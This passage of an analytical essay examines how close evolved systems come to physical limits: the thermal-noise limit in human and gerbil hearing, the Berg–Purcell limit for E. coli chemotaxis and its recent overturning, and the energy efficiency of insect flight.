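In *Sivian and White revisited*, Harrison (2009) applies the formula to the range from 1.9 to 13.4 kHz, where it gives about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ pascals, just under the threshold of hearing. He then models the ear canal as a resonating tube, which lowers the figure slightly. He assumes that thermal noise is the main factor setting the threshold.

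The near match is misleading because the total covers a much wider range of frequencies than the ear uses to detect a tone. The noise grows with the cube of frequency, and about nine-tenths of Harrison's total lies above 6 kHz. Someone listening for a 2 kHz tone relies on the part of the cochlea tuned to about 2 kHz, which barely responds to noise at 10 kHz. With standard estimates of the ear's filter widths, the formula gives much less noise within each filter.

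| Frequency | Width of the ear's filter | Air noise within the filter | Threshold pressure divided by noise pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 130 Hz | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ Pa | 90 |
| 2 kHz | 240 Hz | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ Pa | 34 |
| 4 kHz | 460 Hz | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ Pa | 12 |

Human hearing comes closest to the thermal noise of the air at around 4 kHz, where the faintest audible tone still has 12 times the pressure of the noise. Above that, the hearing threshold rises along with the noise, so the gap stops narrowing. Below 1 kHz, the gap widens as the frequency drops, because the noise falls while the threshold rises.

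Small mammals may hear sounds much closer to the thermal noise of air. Bergevin and colleagues cite recordings in which gerbil nerve fibres responded to 10 kHz sounds at −5 decibels, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ pascals. If the gerbil's filter at that frequency is 1 kHz wide, the thermal noise within it is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ pascals, roughly half the pressure of those sounds.

### Noise in the hair cell

Fluid buffets the bundle, and its ion channels also open and close at random. A channel's chance of being open depends on the bundle's displacement x:

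P(open) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zx/kT)).

Here x is measured from the position where half the channels are open, and z is the gating force, which describes how strongly a movement of the bundle affects a channel. If z is small, a large movement changes the number of open channels only slightly, and chance variation hides the change. From one look at N channels, the best possible estimate of x has an error of about

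2kT / (z√N).

With plausible values of 0.5 piconewtons for the gating force and 50 for the number of channels, the smallest possible error in detecting the hair bundle's displacement is about 2.4 nm, close to the bundle's Brownian motion. In *Channel gating forces govern accuracy of mechano-electrical transduction in hair cells*, van Netten, Dinklo and colleagues (2003) derived a lower bound of this kind from measurements of the current in outer hair cells and its noise.

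This bound is a component limit, since a channel protein with a larger gating force would do better. Recent measurements suggest that hair cells can adjust this force. Joliot, Stickel and Martin (2026), in *Electrical Control of the Transduction Channels’ Gating Force in Mechanosensory Hair Cells*, varied the voltage across the sheet of sensory cells and found that the gating force changed by up to 100% in either direction. By the formula above, doubling the force would halve the error. The force was strong only when the flow of calcium through the channels was intermediate.

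Modellers disagree about which noise in the hair bundle matters most. A 2003 model, *Two adaptation processes in auditory hair cells*, treats noise from the buffeting of fluid as dominant, because the channels switch so quickly that their noise averages out within each oscillation. A 2004 model by Björn Nadrowski, Pascal Martin and Frank Jülicher gives channel noise the larger role. *Amplitude death of coupled hair bundles with stochastic channel noise* (2014) partly reconciles the two views. It finds that the balance depends on the number of channels, and that the two noises are comparable when a bundle has about 20.

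Electrical noise elsewhere in the cell seems to matter less. *The Long Outer-Hair-Cell RC Time Constant* (Altoè and Shera, 2023) models an outer hair cell's response to a barely audible 50 kHz tone, well above the human range. In the model, the signal's power is more than 100 times that of the cell's electrical noise.

### Detecting a signal smaller than the noise

A tone concentrates its energy at one frequency, while thermal noise spreads over many. Suppose heat moves a hair bundle by 3 nm, this noise is spread evenly over 5,000 Hz, and a tone moves the bundle by 0.3 nm. A filter 50 Hz wide, centred on the tone, lets through 1% of the noise power. This reduces the noise amplitude to a tenth, or 0.3 nm, the same as the tone's.

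Filtering averages sound over time, because a filter 50 Hz wide needs about a fiftieth of a second to respond. Sharper tuning removes more noise but blurs the timing of sounds. Reichenbach and Hudspeth list seven ways ears tune themselves, including the resonance of the basilar membrane, electrical resonance in hair cells and synapses that respond best to particular frequencies. They doubt that any ear uses all seven.

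Averaging over cells also reduces noise. If 100 bundles receive the same signal but have independent noise, their average has a tenth of the noise of one bundle. In most hearing organs a gel connects the bundles, so they average their movements before any nerve fires. In the model in *Enhanced signal-to-noise ratios in frog hearing can be achieved through amplitude death* (2013), such coupling can make frog hair bundles better detectors by stopping their spontaneous oscillations.

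The timing of the bundle's movements also carries information. In the 2003 model, a sound whose effect is smaller than the bundle's random movement still nudges the bundle's oscillations into step with it. The nerve can then carry information about the tone even when the bundle moves no further than it does in silence.

Some researchers go further and say that noise improves hearing. Gebeshuber and Rattay argue in *Coding efficiency of inner hair cells at the threshold of hearing* that Brownian motion helps hair cells detect weak signals through "stochastic resonance". When a signal is too weak to reach a detector's threshold, added noise will sometimes push it over, more often at the signal's peaks. This can help a poor detector but never an ideal observer, who already uses all the information in the signal. If hair cells do benefit from noise, they were wasting information without it. Bergevin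 and colleagues report no broad consensus that they benefit.

### What the amplifier can do

In 1948 the physicist Thomas Gold argued that the ear must supply energy to counteract friction, which would otherwise spoil its sharp tuning. He reasoned that such an ear might emit sound, but he detected none. Thirty years later David Kemp recorded faint echoes from human ears after playing clicks. He found none in people with hearing loss but healthy middle ears, so the echoes must have come from the inner ear. Most human ears also emit faint tones spontaneously.

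William Rhode had already found evidence of amplification in 1971. In living squirrel monkeys, the basilar membrane responded to faint sounds far more strongly than it did after death.

Researchers have since found two sources of the extra energy. Outer hair cells shorten and lengthen as their voltage changes, because their membranes contain a motor protein called prestin. Hair bundles can also push. When experimenters moved the base of a flexible glass fibre back and forth by 1 nm, a frog hair bundle attached to the fibre's tip moved by 7 nm and did work on the fibre.

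One explanation is that each bundle, or each segment of the basilar membrane, operates on the verge of oscillating by itself. Near that point, its response grows as the cube root of the sound pressure. A sound with a thousandth of the pressure then produces a tenth of the movement, so the fainter sound is amplified 100 times more. Bergevin and colleagues also rate this explanation as "Unclear", since energy produced in one part of the cochlea may dissipate in another and keep the whole cochlea stable.

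Noise limits how much a bundle gains from working near this point. In 2004, Martin, Nadrowski and Jülicher modelled this effect for the bullfrog in *Active hair-bundle motility harnesses noise to operate near an optimum of mechanosensitivity* and found that a real bundle was close to the model's most sensitive setting. A detector built differently could still be more sensitive.

Amplification enlarges the bundle's random movement along with the signal, so it does not necessarily make fainter sounds detectable. It can help by sharpening the tuning and by raising the signal above noise added later, such as that of the channels. But even when a motor cancels the friction, the fluid still pushes on the bundle with a random force of about √(4kTλB), where λ is the friction and B is the width of the frequency band.

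In *Physical Limits to Auditory Transduction of Hair-Cell Bundles*, Song, Lee and Ahn (2015) tested an artificial hair bundle driven by feedback. As they brought it to the verge of oscillation, it became more sensitive and more sharply tuned, but the smallest force it could detect stayed the same. They concluded that amplification by hair bundles might not lower the threshold of hearing. This result applies most directly to a single bundle, because a real cochlea has many coupled bundles and outer hair cells that add their own force. Animals that lose their outer hair cells have higher hearing thresholds, which shows that amplification matters for the ear as a whole.

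Theorists are still working out when a hair-cell bundle amplifies a signal. *Active energy harvesting and work transduction by hair-cell bundles* (2025) models the energy flowing through a bullfrog bundle while a periodic force drives it. It finds two regimes that might correspond to sensing a signal and amplifying it.

### The claim of a quantum limit

In 1985 Bialek and A. Schweitzer made a much stronger claim, that the ear's sensitivity reaches a limit set by the uncertainty principle. This is the rule in quantum mechanics that a particle's position and momentum cannot both be exact. Their claim would have put hearing at a limit as fundamental as the one photons set for sight.

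Thermal noise makes it hard to believe that quantum effects limit the ear. At 1 kHz, a single quantum of vibration has an energy of about one six-billionth of kT. If heat moves an oscillator at this frequency by 2 nm, quantum uncertainty alone would move it by only about 0.00002 nm. The basilar membrane's movement at threshold is thousands of times larger than that. To be limited by quantum effects, the ear would have to suppress nearly all of its thermal noise, but Song and colleagues found that feedback heats a hair bundle.

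Bialek and Schweitzer published an erratum in 1986, and Bergevin and colleagues describe the claim as erroneous. Bialek's later argument instead compares the thermal movement of a free-standing bundle with its movement at threshold, as above. Bergevin and colleagues object that this comparison ignores amplification and the pooling of signals from many cells.

### How close the ear comes

A perfect detector at the eardrum would be limited only by the noise in the air. Suppose it receives a 4 kHz tone at the human threshold for 0.2 seconds and is set in advance for the tone's frequency and timing. Its d′, which measures how far a signal stands out from noise, is √(2E/N₀). Here E is the squared pressure multiplied by the duration, or 8 × 10⁻¹¹, and N₀ is the noise per hertz, about 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ in matching units. This gives a d′ of about 170, compared with about 1 for a person at threshold, so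 the person's efficiency is roughly (1/170)², or one part in 30,000. This is a rough estimate at the frequency where people come closest to the air noise, but no plausible correction would bring it near 1.

The threshold of hearing is much closer to the noise of the ear's own parts. Reichenbach and Hudspeth report that the basilar membrane vibrates spontaneously by nearly as much as it does in response to a threshold sound. In one set of measurements at around 18 kHz, blocking the middle ear did not reduce this noise, so it did not come from the air. The noise was stronger in more sensitive cochleas, which suggests that the cochlea's amplifier contributes to it, but its ultimate source is uncertain.

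Hearing therefore supports only a weak form of premise 1. Human ears seem to work near a component limit, set by the stiffness, friction and channel proteins of their cells at body temperature, but they are far from the physical limit set by noise in the air. The component limit is known only roughly. To measure the ear's efficiency against it, as Kilpeläinen's team did for sight, researchers would need to know the noise of hair bundles in a living cochlea, which nobody has measured.

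## Counting molecules, a textbook case that did not hold up

In 1977 two physicists calculated the limit on how precisely a cell can measure the concentration of a chemical, and argued that the gut bacterium *E. coli* comes close to it. Their conclusion became standard, though for nearly fifty years nobody measured how close the bacterium comes. When a team did, they found that *E. coli* captures about 1% of the available information.

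### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* is about two micrometres (µm) long. It swims in straight "runs" of about a second, separated by "tumbles" that point it in a random new direction. When the concentration of a food such as the amino acid aspartate is rising, the cell tends to delay its next tumble. Runs towards food therefore last longer on average than runs away from it, and the cell drifts towards the source, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

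A large cell can compare the concentrations at its two ends. *E. coli* is so small that collisions with water molecules turn it around before it could measure the tiny difference between its ends, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. When receptors on its surface bind aspartate, an enzyme inside the cell called CheA becomes less active. Because CheA promotes tumbling, the cell keeps swimming forward. If the concentration then stays high, CheA's activity returns to normal over about seven seconds, so the enzyme responds to changes in concentration, whatever the starting level.

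### The Berg–Purcell limit

Molecules reach a cell by random diffusion, so the number arriving fluctuates even when the concentration is constant. In *Physics of Chemoreception* (1977), Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated how much this limits the cell's precision in measuring concentration.

Suppose that a cell of size a could count every molecule in a volume of water as big as itself, roughly a³. At concentration c it would find about ca³ molecules. The count follows the Poisson distribution, like the number of photons from a dim flash, so a single count gives the concentration with a fractional error of 1/√(ca³). Counting again helps only after new molecules have replaced the old ones. This takes about a²/D, where D measures how fast the molecules diffuse. In a time T the cell can therefore make about DT/a² independent counts, and averaging them divides the error by the square root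 of that number:

δc/c ≈ 1/√(ca³ × DT/a²) = 1/√(DacT).

The Berg–Purcell limit is an estimate of how precisely a cell can measure a concentration by counting molecules. A 1 micromolar solution contains about 600 molecules per cubic micrometre, so a cell 1 µm across that counts them once has an error of about 4%. A small molecule has a diffusion coefficient of about 1,000 µm² per second, so a new set of molecules arrives about every thousandth of a second. In one second the cell can make about 1,000 counts, which reduces the error to about 0.13%. Halving that error would take four times the time, the concentration or the cell size.

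The cell can't get around the limit by stirring the water. Berg and Purcell estimated that it would have to move the water at about 1,000 µm per second, while *E. coli* swims at no more than about 30 µm per second.

A cell can approach the limit with few receptors because a molecule that touches it usually does so many more times before drifting away. In Berg and Purcell's example, the molecule gets about a thousand separate chances to hit a receptor. They calculated that 3,100 binding sites, each 1 nanometre in radius, would catch half as many molecules as a completely covered surface while taking up less than a thousandth of it. By their formula, covering 1% of the surface catches 93% as many. The sites must be spread out, because the same 3,100 in a single patch would catch less than 2% as many.

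### Why people thought *E. coli* reached it

The formula does not show how well any real bacterium performs. To judge that, Berg and Purcell assumed that a cell must detect within a single run whether the concentration is rising or falling.

If the concentration grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, per centimetre, a cell swimming at 20 µm per second would meet a change of about 0.2% in a one-second run, slightly more than the 0.13% error above. In half a second the change would be only 0.1% and the error 0.18%, so the cell could not tell whether it was swimming up or down the gradient. Berg and Purcell found that real runs last slightly longer than the minimum, and concluded that the sensitivity of *E. coli* "approaches that of the cell of optimum design".

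Others repeated this conclusion as established. Lecture slides from the Boulder Summer School's *Applications of Diffusion* (2007) list it among Berg and Purcell's findings. In *Physical limits to biochemical signaling*, Bialek and Setayeshgar wrote that Berg and Purcell had shown that molecule-counting noise directly limits chemotaxis. As late as 2021, the review *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* reported that bacteria seem to detect about as small a change as physics allows.

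Meanwhile theorists refined the bound, and Aquino, Wingreen and Endres (2015) reviewed years of disagreement about it in *Know the single-receptor sensing limit?*. Berg and Purcell's ideal device can count the same molecule twice, and one that absorbs each molecule on arrival has an error about a third smaller. For a single receptor, an estimate based only on how long the receptor stays empty between bindings halves the squared error, because only those durations depend on the concentration. These refinements change the limit by small factors, and nobody had yet measured how far below it a bacterium performed.

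### Measuring the information inside a cell

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues made that measurement in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2025). They posted a first version in 2024, and Nature Physics published the final one in January 2026 as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*.

In 2021, members of the team found that a typical *E. coli* cell gets only about 0.01 bits of information per second in a gradient about a centimetre long. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. At that rate a cell needs about 100 seconds to gather one bit, but it must decide about once a second whether to tumble. The cells still climbed the gradient at nearly the greatest speed that this much information allows.

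To find out why they get so little, the team compared two information rates. The first is how much an ideal observer could learn about the change in concentration from the arrival of every molecule at the receptors, which is the physical limit. The second is how much the same observer could learn from CheA's activity. Later steps in the cell respond to CheA, so they cannot recover information missing from its activity.

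In shallow gradients the first rate depends on a signal-to-noise ratio,

γ = 2rg²v²τ³,

where r is the number of molecules arriving per second, g is the steepness of the gradient, v is the typical speed along it and τ is how long the cell keeps roughly the same direction. The time is cubed for two reasons. A longer run brings a larger change in concentration, which contributes τ² once squared, and it also gives the cell more molecules to count, which contributes another τ.

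The team filmed cells swimming in three concentrations of aspartate and found that τ was about 1.2 seconds. To follow CheA, they attached fluorescent proteins of different colours to two proteins that come together when CheA is active. Energy then passes from one fluorescent protein to the other, so the light from a single cell shows its CheA activity. They stuck cells to the floor of a tiny channel, stepped the concentration up and down ten times and recorded the response. They also held the concentration constant for about 20 minutes and recorded the noise.

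Even at constant concentration, CheA's activity fluctuated over about ten seconds, far more than the random arrival of molecules could explain. In shallow gradients the cells captured at most about 1.4% of the information available at the receptors, and less when the aspartate was much more or much less concentrated than 1 micromolar. In the steepest gradient the team analysed, where the concentration grows by a factor of e over 2.5 millimetres, the share rose to about 10%. When the signal is strong, extra precision adds little information, so a poor sensor captures a larger share without sensing any better.

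These percentages may overstate how close the bacterium comes to the limit. The team calculated the limit for a disc 60 nanometres in radius, the size of the cluster in which *E. coli* packs its receptors. A sphere 1 µm in radius that absorbed every molecule reaching it would catch about 50 times as many. In shallow gradients, *E. coli* would reach less than a tenth of a percent of that sphere's limit. The clustering also suggested that molecule counting does not limit *E. coli*, since Berg and Purcell had shown that a cell limited that way should spread its receptors out.

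The estimate has weaknesses, but only a very large error would bring 1% anywhere near 100%. The team could not measure swimming and signalling in the same cell, so they combined measurements from different cells to describe a typical one. Assuming these traits vary independently, they estimated that the best 5% of cells come about five times closer to the limit, which is still far from it. They tested only laboratory strains and one attractant, aspartate, although *E. coli* is more sensitive to aspartate than to any other known attractant.

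### The mistake in the 1977 argument

Berg and Purcell's calculation of the limit still stands, but they wrongly assumed that a cell must identify the right direction in every run. A cell can climb a gradient even if its runs uphill are only slightly longer on average than its runs downhill, because the small differences add up over many runs.

In Mattingly's notation, Berg and Purcell's condition requires γ above 16/3, or about 5.3. Mattingly's team simulated cells at γ = 0.15, about 35 times lower, and both ideal cells and cells with the measured noise of *E. coli* climbed the gradient. In their review of the field, *Cell sensing*, Mugler and Rose (2026) say the 1977 argument "appears incorrect".

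### What the lost information costs

Losing information slows a cell less than proportionally, because climbing speed grows as the square root of the information rate. A cell with 1% of the available information climbs at about a tenth of the ideal speed, and a cell with 10% climbs at about a third. Robert Endres, who worked on the theory of the limit with Aquino, wrote a commentary in Nature Physics titled *Bacteria may not be good at chemotaxis*. Its preprint, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026), reports that the ideal cell in the team's simulations climbed only a few times faster.

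Endres finds the study compelling but thinks the cells may not need more information. He cites theoretical work by Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola, who argued that bacteria use a cautious strategy that maximizes their minimum food intake, whatever the pattern of concentrations around them. Other researchers have proposed that noise occasionally produces very long runs, which help a cell explore when food is patchy. Endres also wants detailed simulations of the cell's chemistry to test the result, since the team's case relies mainly on information theory.

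Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. *E. coli* has to work across a wide range of concentrations and share its receptor cluster among many chemicals. The cluster amplifies weak signals but probably adds noise. In migrating groups, bacteria create gradients so steep that a poor sensor is good enough. A better sensor might also use more energy than the benefit justifies. Some of these would be component limits, and others would mean that there was little selection for a better sensor. To tell them apart, the team proposes looking for a cell or mutant that comes near the physical limit, because even one would show that the components are not what limits the others.

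*E. coli* may still be optimal in a different sense. According to Technology Networks' *Bacteria Calculate Mathematically Optimal Solutions*, researchers at the University of Tokyo showed that the standard model of its chemotaxis is mathematically equivalent to the best way of processing a noisy signal. A cell can process its signal as well as possible and still be far from the physical limit if most of the noise comes from its own chemistry.

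### The claim for a marine bacterium

Food in the sea often comes in small, brief pulses. Hein, Brumley and colleagues (2016), in *Physical limits on bacterial navigation in dynamic environments*, calculated that physics determines when and where a bacterium can sense such a pulse. In 2019 several of them tested this on *Vibrio ordalii*, a marine species. They created tiny pulses of an attractant, filmed the cells swarming towards them, and adjusted the noise in simulated bacteria until the simulations matched the films. They concluded that *V. ordalii* comes within a factor of about six of the physical limit.

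Mattingly and colleagues dispute the limit used in the marine study, which assumed that a cell makes a fresh estimate every 0.1 seconds. A *V. ordalii* cell keeps its direction for about 0.45 seconds, however, and an ideal cell would average over all of that time. The bound depends on the cube of this time, so the correction raises it by a factor of (0.45/0.1)³, or about 90. The objection is strong, but the team did not measure signalling inside *V. ordalii*, so how far that species is from the limit remains uncertain.

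Endres notes that the marine team's fitted model predicted drift that varied by only a few percent over a wide range of noise levels. If noise hardly affects how the cells move, their movement is a poor guide to how noisy they are.

### The same reasoning about other cells

Chemotaxis in *E. coli* no longer supports premise 1, that some evolved systems perform close to a physical limit. The bound was correct, and the observed run length agreed with it so well that for decades few people paid attention to the missing measurement.

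Similar matches between calculation and observation support the claims for some other cells. Mugler and Rose describe a calculation that an amoeba must average its signals for at least three seconds to follow a chemical gradient as well as it does, and amoebae respond in about that time. According to another calculation, a cancer cell needs at least 15 hours to sense slow-moving fluid by releasing a chemical and detecting which way it drifts, and these cells do migrate over about 15 hours.

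The case for amoebae is stronger than Berg and Purcell's because it starts from how accurately the cells actually move. The calculation for cancer cells assumes that they must keep their error to about 30% or less, much as Berg and Purcell assumed that a bacterium needs to get the direction right in each run. Neither the amoeba case nor the cancer cell case includes a measurement of the information inside the cell, and Mugler and Rose ask whether amoeba-like cells would turn out to be as far from the limit as *E. coli*.

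Some senses are far less precise than physics allows. Mugler and Rose's formula implies that a device the size of a cell could measure temperature to one part in a million in less than a microsecond. But some bacteria sense temperature through pairs of proteins that join and separate, with an error of around 10%. Textbooks seldom mention such examples, so the famous cases may be a biased sample.

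## How efficient insect flight is

People admire the eye, the ear and *E. coli* for the information they extract, and insect flight for its efficient use of energy. Insects have much to gain from efficiency because their metabolic rate in flight can reach 50 to 100 times the resting rate, according to *Wing hinge dynamics influence stroke amplitudes in flapping wing insects*. Even so, a fruit fly uses about forty times the minimum power that could keep it in the air.

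Claims about flight efficiency often mix three steps between food and lift:

- Muscle efficiency is the share of food energy that the flight muscles turn into mechanical work.
- Transmission efficiency is the share of that work that moves the wings against the air. The rest goes into speeding up the wings, and the insect loses it unless something recovers it at the end of each stroke.
- Aerodynamic efficiency is the least power that could support the insect's weight, divided by the power its wings spend on the air.

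### The least power for hovering

A hovering insect stays up by pushing air down. Suppose its wings sweep a disc of area A and drive air of density ρ through it at speed v. The air keeps accelerating below the disc and ends up moving at 2v. Each second a mass of ρAv gains a speed of 2v, so the upward force is 2ρAv². This force must equal the weight W, so v = √(W/2ρA). The power is the force times the speed of the air at the disc:

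P = Wv = W^1.5 / √(2ρA).

A 1 mg fruit fly weighs about 10⁻⁵ newtons, and its 2.5 mm long wings can sweep a disc of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ m². To hover, the fly must push air down through the disc at about 0.46 metres per second, which takes about 4.6 microwatts (µW).

This bound assumes a fixed wing length. Wings twice as long would sweep four times the area and halve the minimum power, so there is a least power for holding up a milligram only when the size of the disc is fixed. The formula also ignores viscosity and assumes that air flows evenly through the whole disc, so a real fly can't reach the bound.

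In a virtual-reality arena that prompts fruit flies to produce as much lift as they can, their muscle efficiency is about 10%, assuming perfect recovery of the wings' energy. Their aerodynamic efficiency is about 26%. Barton, Ayer and colleagues, in *Flight muscle properties and aerodynamic performance of Drosophila expressing a flightin transgene*, found similar efficiencies in ordinary flies and in two genetically altered strains that beat their wings more slowly. For a 1 mg fly, these percentages imply the following:

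| Step | Efficiency of the step | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy used | – | 180 µW |
| Muscle work | 10% | 18 µW |
| Work on the air | 100% (assumed) | 18 µW |
| Least power for hovering | 26% | 4.6 µW |

The fly's overall efficiency is about 2.6%, even without assuming that it recovers all of the wings' energy. If it recovers less, its muscles must be doing more work on the same food, so muscle efficiency is higher and transmission efficiency is lower by the same factor. A fly that is only hovering is probably slightly less efficient, because muscle efficiency rises with the force the fly produces.

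### From food to muscle work

Ellington (1985), in *Power and Efficiency of Insect Flight Muscle*, estimated muscle efficiency for a bumblebee, a honeybee and a drone fly. He calculated from high-speed films of hovering insects that moving the wings through the air takes 167 to 186 watts per kilogram of flight muscle. Other biologists had measured the oxygen these species use while hovering. Each millilitre of oxygen releases about 20 joules of food energy, so the muscles were consuming 2,000 to 3,700 watts per kilogram.

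The muscles' output is harder to determine, because they may also have to supply the energy that speeds up the wings. If none of that energy is recovered, they would need to produce 441 to 568 watts per kilogram. Their efficiency would then be 12–29%, in line with the 20–30% that biologists expected from measurements on vertebrates. If all of it is recovered, their efficiency is only 5–8%. Ellington called this "an unpleasant choice", since either the muscles or the flight system as a whole must be inefficient.

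Ellington concluded that the muscles are less than 10% efficient, but described his evidence as "persuasive but indirect". Biologists had already found springy material in the insect body, including a rubbery protein called resilin. An earlier estimate also put the most power that muscle can sustain at about 250 watts per kilogram, half of what these insects would need without springs. A rival model allowed 340 to 400 watts per kilogram, which would raise the muscle efficiency to 11–17%. Ellington objected that this model ignored the space between muscle fibres and used the peak force instead of the average.

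Dickinson and Lighton (1995), in *Muscle efficiency and elastic storage in the flight motor of Drosophila*, measured the gas exchange and wing movements of fruit flies at the same time and found a muscle efficiency of 10%. They also found that recovering just 10% of the energy in a spring might be enough to minimize the energy used in flight. A wing that is slowing down still pushes against the air, so part of its energy does work that the muscles would otherwise do.

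A muscle efficiency of 10% is far below the physical limit. Thermodynamics would let a muscle turn nearly all the available energy of its fuel into work, because a muscle is not a heat engine and the usual limit on engines does not apply to it. Vertebrate muscles are two or three times as efficient with the same kinds of protein.

Flight muscle seems to come close to a limit on power, because several structures share the limited space inside each fibre. In a locust, mitochondria, which supply the energy, fill about 30% of the fibre. The membranes that switch each contraction on and off fill about 20%, which leaves half for the filaments that pull. Faster wingbeats require more mitochondria and leave less room for filaments. Flies, bees and beetles save space with a different type of muscle, in which stretching triggers the next contraction, so it needs very little switching membrane.

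Ellington estimated that locust muscle can produce at most about 80 watts per kilogram, and an earlier analysis found that locust flight requires 67 to 100. If both are right, a flying locust uses nearly all the power its muscles can deliver. That doesn't make the muscles efficient, since they waste about nine-tenths of the energy they use.

### Springs and resonance

In most insects, the flight muscles attach to the wall of the thorax, the middle section of the body. They squeeze the thorax, and a hinge turns this small movement into a large sweep of the wings. The thorax then springs back and returns some of the wings' energy.

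Any mass on a spring has a resonant frequency, at which a push of a given size moves it furthest. Biologists have long believed that many insects flap at their resonant frequency, which seems ideal for saving energy. *Dimensional analysis of spring-wing systems reveals performance metrics for resonant flapping-wing flight* describes the evidence for this as largely indirect, based on correlations between wingbeat frequency and wing inertia or on comparisons of energy budgets.

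The best direct test concerns the hawkmoth *Manduca sexta*. Earlier estimates, reviewed in *Indirect actuation reduces flight power requirements in Manduca sexta* (Gau, Gravish and Sponberg, 2019), suggested that perfect springs could cut the moth's total flight power by 20–35%. *The hawkmoth wingbeat is not at resonance* (Gau, Wold and colleagues, 2022) models the moth using measurements of thorax stiffness, wing inertia and air resistance. The model's resonant frequency is about 14 beats per second, but the moth flaps at about 25.

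In the model, the team assumed a muscle force 4.5 times greater than measured, because isolated muscles had produced too little force to move the wings as far as they move in flight. With the measured force, the resonant frequency was 17.7 beats per second, still well below 25. Setting the two most influential measurements to the extremes of their uncertainty raised it only to 20.

Flapping above resonance costs the moth less than one might expect. The share of the wings' energy that the thorax can return is

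(f₀ / f)²,

where f is the wingbeat frequency and f₀ is the frequency at which the wings would swing on the spring without air resistance. For the hawkmoth, f₀ is about 19, so the thorax can return about 57% of the energy. In exchange, the moth gets better control. It can change its wingbeat frequency by up to 16% from one stroke to the next, which would be difficult at resonance because it would first have to get rid of the energy built up over many strokes.

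Wold, Aiello and colleagues (2024), in *Moth resonant mechanics are tuned to wingbeat frequency and energetic demands*, applied a similar model to ten species of moth. On average the thorax returned 57% of the wings' energy, but one hawkmoth recovered only 20%, while the slowest silkmoth's thorax was slightly stiffer than perfect recovery required. Silkmoths generally flapped closer to resonance than hawkmoths did. This makes sense because adult silkmoths can't eat and must live on stored energy, while hawkmoths need agility to hover at flowers. The share of muscle work that goes into moving air, called transmission efficiency above and "aerodynamic efficiency" in the paper, was about 10% higher in silkmoths.

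Whether other insects flap at resonance depends partly on which resonance is meant. Gau and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that honeybees do, whereas *Revisiting resonance in flapping flight*, a conference abstract, reports that both moths and bees flap above their resonant frequency. An older estimate for dragonflies gave a wingbeat frequency of 29 per second and a resonant frequency of 20. *Subtle frequency matching reveals resonant phenomenon in the flight of Odonata* nevertheless reports resonance in dragonflies and damselflies. It distinguishes the resonance of the thorax from that of the flexible wing, and an insect could flap at one but not the other.

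### From wing motion to lift

A fruit fly's wings are so small and slow that air resists them strongly. The fly uses about two-thirds of its aerodynamic power to overcome drag on its wings and only a third to push air down. That third is still more than the minimum needed, because flapping wings move air unevenly. *Wing Design in Flies* reports that gliding wings reach 70–85% of the ideal efficiency for an even flow, and that flapping moth wings reach much less.

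*Energy-minimizing kinematics in hovering insect flight* (Berman and Wang, 2007) describes a computer search for the wing motions that support an insect's weight with the least power. The search covered a fruit fly, a bumblebee and a hawkmoth, whose masses span a factor of about a thousand. The best motions closely resembled those of real insects. The search kept each insect's mass, wing size and wing shape fixed, treated the wings as rigid, and used a simplified model of the air forces. It therefore shows how well insects use the wings they have, but not whether other wings would be better.

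Wu and Sun (2014), in *Wing Kinematics in a Hovering Dronefly Minimize Power Expenditure*, considered other wing motions that would also support the fly's weight and keep its body level, and concluded that its actual motion uses the least power. As with the marine bacterium, this match with the optimum is strong evidence only if other motions would use noticeably more power.

Real wings bend, and in 2009 John Young and colleagues tested whether this helps. They filmed locusts and simulated the airflow around their wings, then checked the simulation against the flow around real locusts. With the wingbeat unchanged, flattening the curve of the wings while keeping their twist increased the energy needed for flight, and removing the twist as well increased it further. The details of the locust's wing therefore save energy, but the team tested only simpler wings, so another shape might save more.

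Flies' wings also seem well shaped for producing force. A wing's aspect ratio is its length relative to its width, and according to *Wing Design in Flies*, hovering, insect-like wings produce the most force at a ratio of about 3. Fruit flies, houseflies and blowflies all have ratios between 2.6 and 3.2. But longer, narrower wings waste less power on uneven airflow, so the shape that produces the most force may not be the most energy-efficient.

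Calculations for an idealized wing suggest that flapping can take less aerodynamic power than the steady motion engineers usually prefer for wings and blades. In 2009, Umberto Pesavento and Jane Wang solved the equations of airflow around a two-dimensional wing that had to support a fixed weight. Most flapping motions needed more power than the best steady motion, but the best ones needed up to 27% less. The wing had no tips and the result covers only aerodynamic power, so it does not show that any insect achieves this saving, but it does undermine the assumption that an insect with propellers would be more efficient.

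### Animals and machines

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, compared evolved flyers with engineered ones. According to *flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, "Evolution mostly won," and the comparison bears on how artificial minds might compare with evolved ones.

Which flyer is most efficient depends on the measure. One measure is the distance travelled per unit of energy, multiplied by mass. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* gives the albatross a score of 1.4–3.0 kilogram-metres per joule, two to eight times that of a Boeing 747-400. A version updated in 2022 adds the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone, which scores 111.7.

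These scores do not measure only how efficient the flyer is. In level flight through still air, multiplying a score by the strength of gravity gives

lift-to-drag ratio × share of energy that becomes thrust.

This comes to 4–8 for the Boeing, which is plausible for an airliner. The albatross's 14–29 would require a lift-to-drag ratio of about 70 to 150 if its muscles turned a fifth of its food energy into work, and no bird comes close to that. The albatross's figure is so high because it takes energy from the wind. The Zephyr's figure is about 1,100, although the best gliders have lift-to-drag ratios of only about 70, so the calculation probably leaves out most of the sunlight the drone uses.

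AI Impacts' other measure, distance per unit of energy, favours light flyers. A monarch butterfly covers 100,000–600,000 metres per kilojoule and the Zephyr drone covers 1,490, but the butterfly weighs about half a gram and the drone about 75 kilograms. Monarchs also rely heavily on the wind. Neither measure is very informative about insects that hover.

Kruyt and colleagues (2014) spun 26 wings from 12 kinds of hummingbird, measured the lift they produced and the power they needed, and compared them with the rotor of a miniature military helicopter. The average hummingbird wing was about as efficient as the rotor, and the best was more than 20% more efficient. The wings spun steadily in one direction, so the experiment compared the shapes of wings and blades without the effects of flapping or muscles.

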